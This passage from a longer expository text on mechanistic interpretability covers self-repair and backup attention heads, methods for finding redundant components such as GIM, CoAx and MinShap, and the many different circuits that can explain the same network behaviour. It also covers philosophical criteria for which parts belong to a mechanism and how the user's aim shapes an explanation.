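They traced another part of the repair to individual neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution and cancel less when the head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for a large share. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution in more than 40 percent of the cases they examined, although each layer has 11,008 neurons. But the neurons differed between prompts, so a researcher could not simply add a fixed group of them to the circuit as the backup.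 For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

It is still unclear why a network would compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda propose that several heads can do the same job and that an earlier head's output signals to later ones that the job is done. Removing the earlier head leaves in place a signal that the job still needs doing, and a later head responds to it. In support of this, they found that GPT-2's backup heads copy names on some ordinary text. These heads also began copying names in the test sentences when given the activation that the name movers normally read. Other heads, including induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, seem not to have backups, so the proposal probably does not apply to every part of a network.

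### Attention that moves to another position

Compensation can also occur inside a single attention head. A head gives each earlier position in the text a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the information at those positions. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) point out in *GIM* that lowering one score raises the other weights, which can hide the effect of the change.

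In one example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If a researcher removes the first score, its weight moves to the second position and the output is still 1. If the researcher removes the second score instead, its weight moves to the first position and the output is again 1. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher removes both scores, because the weight then moves to the third position.

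Methods that estimate importance from gradients miss the two positions as well. Let $w_j$ be the weight at position $j$, and let $g_j$ be how much the network's output would rise per unit of extra weight there. The gradient for the score at position $j$ is

$$w_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k w_k g_k\Big),$$

so a score matters only if its position is more or less useful than the weighted average. In the example, the average is 1 and both active positions also have a value of 1, so both gradients are zero.

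Edin and colleagues tested for this effect in instruction-tuned language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They removed the two highest attention scores separately and then together. Removing both tended to have a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals, for example when Llama 3.2 1B judged whether claims were true. They measured the change within the attention calculation instead of running the rest of the model, so backups in later layers could not have caused the difference.

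The proposed remedy, GIM, changes only how the gradient is calculated. It recomputes the softmax with weights spread more evenly, which usually stops the terms from cancelling, and it treats the normalisation as constant. It also divides the gradient wherever the network multiplies quantities. On a set of yes-or-no questions, deleting the words that GIM ranked highest lowered the output of Llama 3.2 1B by 69 percent on average, compared with 18 percent for the words ranked highest by a plain gradient method.

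The change to the softmax accounts for only part of this gain. For most models, it added to the improvement from the other two changes, but for Qwen 2.5 1.5B it sometimes made the ranking worse. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that more even weights affect the gradient in other ways, so the improvement does not prove that they corrected for this kind of repair specifically.

### Finding the backups

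GIM targets parts that were already active. Finding a dormant backup is harder, and Gong and colleagues prove a limit on what can be learned from the intact network. They construct a backup and an irrelevant component that have the same activation and gradient, and neither has an effect when removed alone. The backup always writes its signal, but later layers don't use it while the primary component works. As a result, no measure based only on these three properties can distinguish the two.

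Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), therefore compares two states of the network. The researcher has to supply a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers, and then proceeds as follows for every other head $u$:

1. Remove $u$ from the intact network and record the change $\delta_u$ in the scores of all possible next tokens.
2. Remove the whole of $S$ and take the resulting scores as a new baseline.
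3. Remove $u$ as well, and record the further change $\delta_{u\mid S}$.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The result is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E(\delta_{u\mid S})-\mathcal E(\delta_u),\qquad \mathcal E(\delta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i p_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2\Big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact network gives token $i$, and $\bar\delta$ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. The measure $\mathcal E$ is the variance of the changes across tokens. A change that is the same for every token does not affect $\mathcal E$, because it would not alter the prediction.

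The subtraction keeps heads that always matter from crowding out the backups:

| Head | Effect with the primary set in place | Effect after its removal | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needed either way | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the whole primary set at once also matters, because if any one of three name movers were enough, removing only one or two would leave the backup dormant. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect, $\delta_{u\mid S}-\delta_u$, equals the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$, including those that involve several members at once. The method obtains this sum without measuring each interaction. For GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs over the test sentences, not counting the run of the intact network. Measuring only pairwise interactions takes 567.

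The test was whether a ranking of GPT-2's 141 other heads placed the eight known backups at the top. The score was the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect after removal of the name movers | 0.758 |
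| Growth in a gradient estimate | 0.938 |
| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

The last two rows are nearly tied, which shows that comparing two states matters more than how the effect is measured. Measuring the effect only with the name movers removed gives a much smaller improvement.

Several controls make it unlikely that any damage of similar size would expose the same heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With the 16 best matches as the primary set, the ROC-AUC averaged only 0.40. For the name movers, holding the normalisation fixed raised the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described did not produce the result. Replacing outputs with averages or with values from other inputs also worked slightly better than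 replacing them with zeros.

In practice, a researcher would find the method less accurate than its score for the whole ranking suggests. Only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads, and six were among the top 20. The known backups are also not an independent standard, because Wang and colleagues identified them by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution, which is close to that original procedure, scored 0.971.

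A simpler measure, how closely the size of a head's output followed that of the name movers, also did well without removing anything, with a ROC-AUC of 0.93. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only measures taken on each component separately. It suggests that real backups can be detected in the intact network, even though a perfectly dormant one need not be detectable there.

After the name movers were removed, holding CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Another test removed the eight heads along with the name movers. The resulting margin differed by 0.99 from the margin when the known backups were removed instead. This is not a close match, since the difference for random heads was 1.24, but removing CoAx's heads reproduced the overall predictions clearly better than removing random heads did.

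For networks without a list of known backups, Gong and colleagues measured repair directly by holding each head at its original output after removing a primary set. CoAx's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. In eight other language models, adding the heads CoAx selected completed a circuit for repeated sequences better than adding random ones. They did better than each model's next most typical induction heads in only five of the eight. The evidence is therefore strong for one well-studied circuit but much weaker for backups in general.

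### Counting only the smallest contribution

CoAx looks for parts whose importance depends on what else is present. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, use the same dependence to decide which parts are redundant. They replace the average in the Shapley value with the minimum:

$$\phi_j^{\min}=\min_S\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

A part counts as non-redundant only if it contributes whatever else is already present.

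They illustrate the difference with a chain of three variables and an outcome. Each variable equals the previous one plus new random variation, and so does the outcome $Y$:

$$X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to Y.$$

Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing to a prediction of $Y$. Their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for $X_3$, because they help in orders where they come before $X_3$. Under the minimum, they get 0 and only $X_3$ gets a positive score. That is the right choice for predicting $Y$ from as few variables as possible, but someone explaining how $Y$ comes about would also want the earlier steps.

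The method assumes null monotonicity, which means that a part that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. If the minimum is zero, the part therefore adds nothing to the complete set of other parts. The assumption fails when the output depends only on whether two coin flips match, because either flip adds nothing alone but determines the output once the other is known. For input variables, Zheng and Raskutti prove null monotonicity from two other assumptions, which rule out coincidences like the coin flips and any influence of the outcome on the inputs.

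They argue that the assumption should hold approximately for SAE latents, whose contributions roughly add up, and for circuits made of separate modules. They warn that strong redundancy, or a network that reorganises itself under ablation, may violate it. Ordinary chains of components are also a problem. In GPT-2, some heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring one of these heads to a network without name movers would probably do nothing, so the head's minimum would be near zero even though the intact network depends on it.

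Redundant parts cause trouble even when the assumption holds. In the French network, no single latent is needed on an ordinary sentence, so A, B and C all have a minimum of zero if the researcher records only the language of the continuation. Deleting every latent with a score of zero would then stop the network from continuing in French. Zheng and Raskutti link the score to the smallest sufficient set only when that set is unique, and here any one of the three latents is sufficient. A researcher would have to delete one latent at a time and recalculate the scores after each deletion.

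For choosing input variables, the method has clear advantages over leaving out one variable at a time. In simulated data from a linear model where 8 of 20 variables mattered, the sets it chose in different samples overlapped by 98 percent on average, compared with 71 percent for leaving out one at a time. The simulations did not test parts inside a network, so it is unclear how well the method would work on circuits or latents.

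### Whether a dormant backup belongs in the explanation

Edin and colleagues argue that a component should get credit only if it contributed before any removal. They compare two active copies to two soldiers in a firing squad who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, where either shot alone would have been fatal and both soldiers are responsible. They give a dormant backup no credit, just as cancer would not be a cause of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's death even if he would have died of it later had he survived the assassination in Sarajevo.

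On this view, an explanation of how GPT-2 completes a sentence should list the parts that completed it. A short list is also more practical, because different removals can trigger different backups, and a list that covered every possible removal could grow very long. Rushing and Nanda warn that some of those backups might respond only to activations that no real input produces. Including them would then describe the experiment more than the network's ordinary behaviour.

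Gong and colleagues take the opposite view, that causal explanations of self-repairing networks must include the backups. An explanation that lists only the name movers leads to wrong predictions about what happens when they are removed. Gong and colleagues measured this error by removing the name movers from both the full network and a circuit and comparing how far the margin fell in each. The drops differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups and by 0.24 after CoAx's top eight heads were added. Adding random heads instead did not reduce the difference. Wang and colleagues' completeness requirement leads to the same conclusion, because under it a circuit must respond to removals as the network does.

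The disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates afterwards, and suggest that formal theories of actual causation may help. Those theories can establish that a component caused the output on a particular run, but someone who plans to disable that component also needs to know about its backup. An explanation can cover both if it states when each component acts, for example that the name movers supply the name and the backup heads largely replace them when they are missing. Listing all eleven heads as equal contributors would misdescribe the intact run.

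Whether a component is dormant also depends on the inputs. The backup heads contribute little on the test sentences, but they copy names on some other text. An explanation of how GPT-2 copies names in general should therefore include them, even if nobody intends to remove any components. When the normalisation step compensates for a removal, no other component takes over. An explanation can cover this by stating how the remaining contributions grow when the activation shrinks, without listing more components.

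## Which parts are needed when several explanations work

Even in a network without backups, two circuits with different parts can each reproduce the same behaviour. One circuit may need a part that the other doesn't contain. Researchers have to decide how to handle cases where working circuits contain different parts before they can say whether the network needs that part.

### Three rules for keeping parts

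In the earlier network of seven components, the contributions were $m=2$, $a=3$, $b=-3$, $d=1$, $e=1$, $f=-2$ and $z=0$, and the output was 2. Its four subset-minimal circuits are $\{m\}$, $\{d,e\}$, $\{a,d,f\}$ and $\{a,e,f\}$. Each outputs 2, and no smaller selection of its parts does. A researcher could keep the intersection (the parts found in every minimal circuit), the union (the parts in at least one) or a single circuit chosen for a purpose.

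| Rule | Parts kept | Their output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | none | 0 |
| Union | $m, a, d, e, f$ | 5 |
| Chosen circuit, here the shortest | $m$ | 2 |

The intersection is empty because $\{m\}$ and $\{d,e\}$ share no elements. The union also fails because it leaves out $b$, which normally cancels $a$ but belongs to no minimal circuit. Combining several working explanations can therefore produce one that doesn't work.

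The outcome depends on what "minimal" means. Only $\{m\}$ is cardinal-minimal, so under that definition all three rules keep $m$ and nothing else.

The answer also depends on what replaces the omitted parts. $\{m\}$ works because the other contributions happen to add up to zero. Suppose instead that a circuit has to work whenever each omitted component contributes anything between zero and its normal value, a requirement similar to the test by Hadad and colleagues. Omitting any component other than $z$ can then shift the output by at least 1, so the only minimal circuit contains all six components other than $z$. This requirement removes the ambiguity, but the explanation then includes almost the whole network.

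More than one circuit can pass a strict test. The earlier network that needs component $r$ and either $p$ or $q$ has two minimal circuits, $\{r,p\}$ and $\{r,q\}$. Their intersection, $\{r\}$, is necessary but not sufficient, and their union has one more component than the behaviour requires.

### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its possible circuits as a separate network, and 85 always gave the right answer.

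For each of these circuits, they looked for logical operations that its neurons could be performing. Several often fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It computes OR if outputs of 1 and 2 both count as "on", but AND if only 2 does. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the variables in one of the algorithms would. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in all.

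As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, counting only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Networks trained on several tasks at once, up to four, had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

The problem may also affect networks trained on less artificial tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that any working circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

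The explanations disagree less about which parts are needed than these counts suggest. The 85 circuits did not have to be minimal, so two of them may differ only by a connection that does nothing. Many of the interpretations disagree about what a neuron does, not about whether it belongs in the circuit. But choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. In the seven-component network, the main reason to prefer $\{m\}$ to $\{d,e\}$ is that it has one part fewer.

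### Different circuits, similar function

Language models are too large for an exhaustive count, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers tested five conditions, one for each of four word-frequency bands and one mixing all four. They extracted three circuits per condition in each model, or 75 in total. Their extraction method removes connections one at a time as long as the output changes little.

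In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for different word-frequency bands came from repeating the extraction on new examples, although the circuits seemed to specialise by frequency. Two circuits for different bands had 37 percent of their combined connections in common, and two circuits for the same band had only 39 percent in common. Circuits from the same band also performed almost equally well on each other's test data.

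The intersection, meaning the connections found in all five conditions, was again a poor explanation. It recovered 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 percent in the largest. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap. This majority rule also worked on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the extractions.

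The pattern resembles the network that needs $r$ and either $p$ or $q$. Removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model left at most 1 of 225 test examples correct, which suggests that the circuits are not separate routes. They probably share some connections that copying requires and differ in others that can replace one another.

Other tests supported the view that the circuits carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues started with the shared connections and added those they had classed as specific to one band. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on that band. They also replaced the model's activation at the final position with one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, this switched the output to the other prompt's target at least 94 percent of the time.

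To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. In those six, the parts specific to the copying circuit gave no benefit on recall, and vice versa.

However, the Pythia circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92 percent on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72 percent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. A rare-word circuit is still the better choice for someone who cares about rare words.

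The way researchers test a circuit partly determines whether they notice that it is incomplete. An edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest model, accuracy for the connections shared by all conditions was 85 percentage points higher at source level than at edge level. A source-level test would therefore have made the shared connections look nearly sufficient, although most of that accuracy came from other connections.

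The study shows that the extraction method is unstable and that several circuits work about equally well. It does not establish that the models contain several independent pathways. Makou and colleagues say that showing this would require targeted removal of multiple circuits. Much of the apparent redundancy could therefore come from how the method chooses among connections.

### Agreement across examples and tasks

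Circuits can also differ because the inputs differ. Li and Subramani measured what share of the parts in a single example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. The table shows this share and specificity, which is how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit than when they removed those of other tasks. They scored parts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

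| Parts | Median share that recurs, EAP-IG | Median share that recurs, RelP | Extra loss, EAP-IG | Extra loss, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but barely specific to a task, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

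Requiring a part to appear in every example's circuit made these problems worse. Under EAP-IG, the recurring share fell to 38.5 percent on average for heads and blocks, and to almost zero for neurons. The parts that meet this requirement may also reveal little about a particular task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text.

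Two addition problems may need different neurons, and each circuit may be right about its own problem, so low recurrence doesn't have to mean that explanations compete. The disagreement between the two scoring methods is harder to explain this way. Their circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had only 23 percent of their combined components in common, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had 56 percent in common.

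### When a part belongs to a mechanism

Biologists face similar questions, because organisms also contain redundant parts. Philosophers of science have tried to say when a part belongs to a mechanism, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies their work to neural networks. On this account, a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities produce a phenomenon, so researchers must specify the phenomenon before they can identify the parts.

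Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes what the part does. If neither is true, the part does not belong, and if only one is true, the test is inconclusive. To apply the test to a neural network, a researcher can ablate or activate the part, and can switch between inputs that do and do not produce the behaviour.

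To identify background conditions, it helps to test both whether removing a component affects a task and whether the task affects the component. Stopping someone's heart prevents them from finishing a sentence, but asking them to finish a sentence hardly changes what the heart does. Similarly, a component that does the same thing on every task may be a background condition, even if removing it ruins performance on all of them.

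Redundancy makes the test harder to apply. In the French network, removing the accent detector while the network processes an ordinary sentence changes nothing, because the word detector is enough. Craver deals with this by cancelling the contributions of redundant parts before testing. With the word detector off, removing the accent detector stops the French output. The accent detector also becomes active when the input changes from English to French, so it passes the test in both directions.

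Like the minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues, this tests a part after others have been removed, so the duplicate latents B and C would pass here too. But Craver also requires a component to be a real part of the system. B and C are two descriptions of one detector, so they do not count as two parts of the network. The criterion can therefore exclude duplicates that the SAE created, if the researcher can tell where they came from.

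The test leaves some cases open, including a perfectly dormant backup. Such a component affects the behaviour once the usual component is removed, but in the intact network its activity does not change when the behaviour occurs.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that half of Craver's test is not a proper experiment, because nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing the parts that make it up. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that this half of the test actually changes the mechanism's input, and that a component belongs to the mechanism if it lies on the causal path from input to output. By this standard, both French detectors belong to the mechanism when the network processes an ordinary sentence, but a completely dormant backup does not.

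In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens instead starts with a full causal account of an event and removes as much as possible while what remains still guarantees the event. He applies the union rule, counting a factor as a difference-maker if it appears in at least one such reduced account. For an ordinary French sentence, one can keep either detector and drop the other, so both qualify. A dormant backup does not qualify, because the account must describe the process that actually produced the event.

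Leaving a part out of this kind of account means making no claim about it, which is different from setting it to zero. In the seven-component network, knowing that $m$ contributes 2 does not guarantee an output of 2 unless one also knows that the other contributions add up to zero. Strevens allows abstract statements like this, so the account need not list each contribution. A circuit diagram that shows only $m$ omits the cancellation that the explanation depends on.

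### Whether the network or the user decides

Neither philosophical test determines how detailed an explanation should be. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the best explanation depends on the user's concepts and aims. An explanation is easier to understand if it fits the concepts the user already has. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model. Maximum precision is not always best, because it captures noise as well as useful structure.

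In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any one level as the only real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, feature splitting is not necessarily a failure, since dictionaries of different widths may suit different purposes.

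Other researchers want to find the network's true features, regardless of how anyone plans to use them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also defend a version of this view. They hold that a trained network has a single "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. In their sense, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not only its output, match the network's.

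The two claims are compatible if the network determines which explanations are accurate and the user's aims determine which accurate explanation is most useful. In the seven-component network, removing $m$ lowers the output from 2 to 0, and removing $d$ lowers it to 1. The circuit $\{m\}$ explains only the drop to 0, and $\{d,e\}$ explains only the drop to 1. Both drops are facts about the network, but the user's aims determine whether an explanation has to cover both.

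Finding a unique accurate explanation may still be impossible in practice. Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for two different algorithms even when they compared internal states under intervention. They suggest a stricter standard: an explanation must account for all of a network's internal states and justify every omission. They also note that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

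### Predicting, deleting and certifying absence

The user's aim matters most when a behaviour has alternatives. For the network that needs $r$ and either $p$ or $q$, three common aims call for different information:

| Aim | What the user needs to know | In this network |
|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary behaviour | One circuit that works on the expected inputs | $\{r,p\}$ or $\{r,q\}$ |
| Delete a capability | Parts whose removal leaves no working circuit | $r$, or both $p$ and $q$ |
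| Certify its absence | That nothing in the network produces it on any relevant input | No list of known circuits is enough |

To predict a model's behavior, a user can choose the shortest circuit that works and ignore the alternatives. The choice still depends on which inputs the user expects, as Makou and colleagues found when they tested Pythia circuits for common words on rarer words.

To delete an ability, the engineer must disable at least one part of every working circuit, but need not remove their union. Removing $r$ does this with the fewest parts. If other abilities also depend on $r$, removing $p$ and $q$ instead may do less damage. But parts that serve only one ability are hard to find. When Li and Subramani removed the heads and blocks that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's, they usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the intended one. Addition was the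 exception, losing 95 percent of its accuracy while other tasks lost 25 percent. Their results for neurons suggest that smaller parts make better targets.

The engineer also has to test the edited network as a whole, because removing more parts can restore the behaviour. In the seven-component network, removing $m$ changes the output from 2 to 0, but removing $f$ as well changes it back to 2.

Certifying that a circuit is absent is the hardest aim, because the auditor has to rule out circuits that nobody has found. Repeated extractions find different connections, and different scoring methods select different components, so a failed search with one method is weak evidence of absence. A circuit may also act only on rare inputs or after the network loses another part. Verifiers like those of Hadad and colleagues can certify absence only in small networks. For a large language model, an auditor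 can report only which searches found nothing and which inputs they covered.
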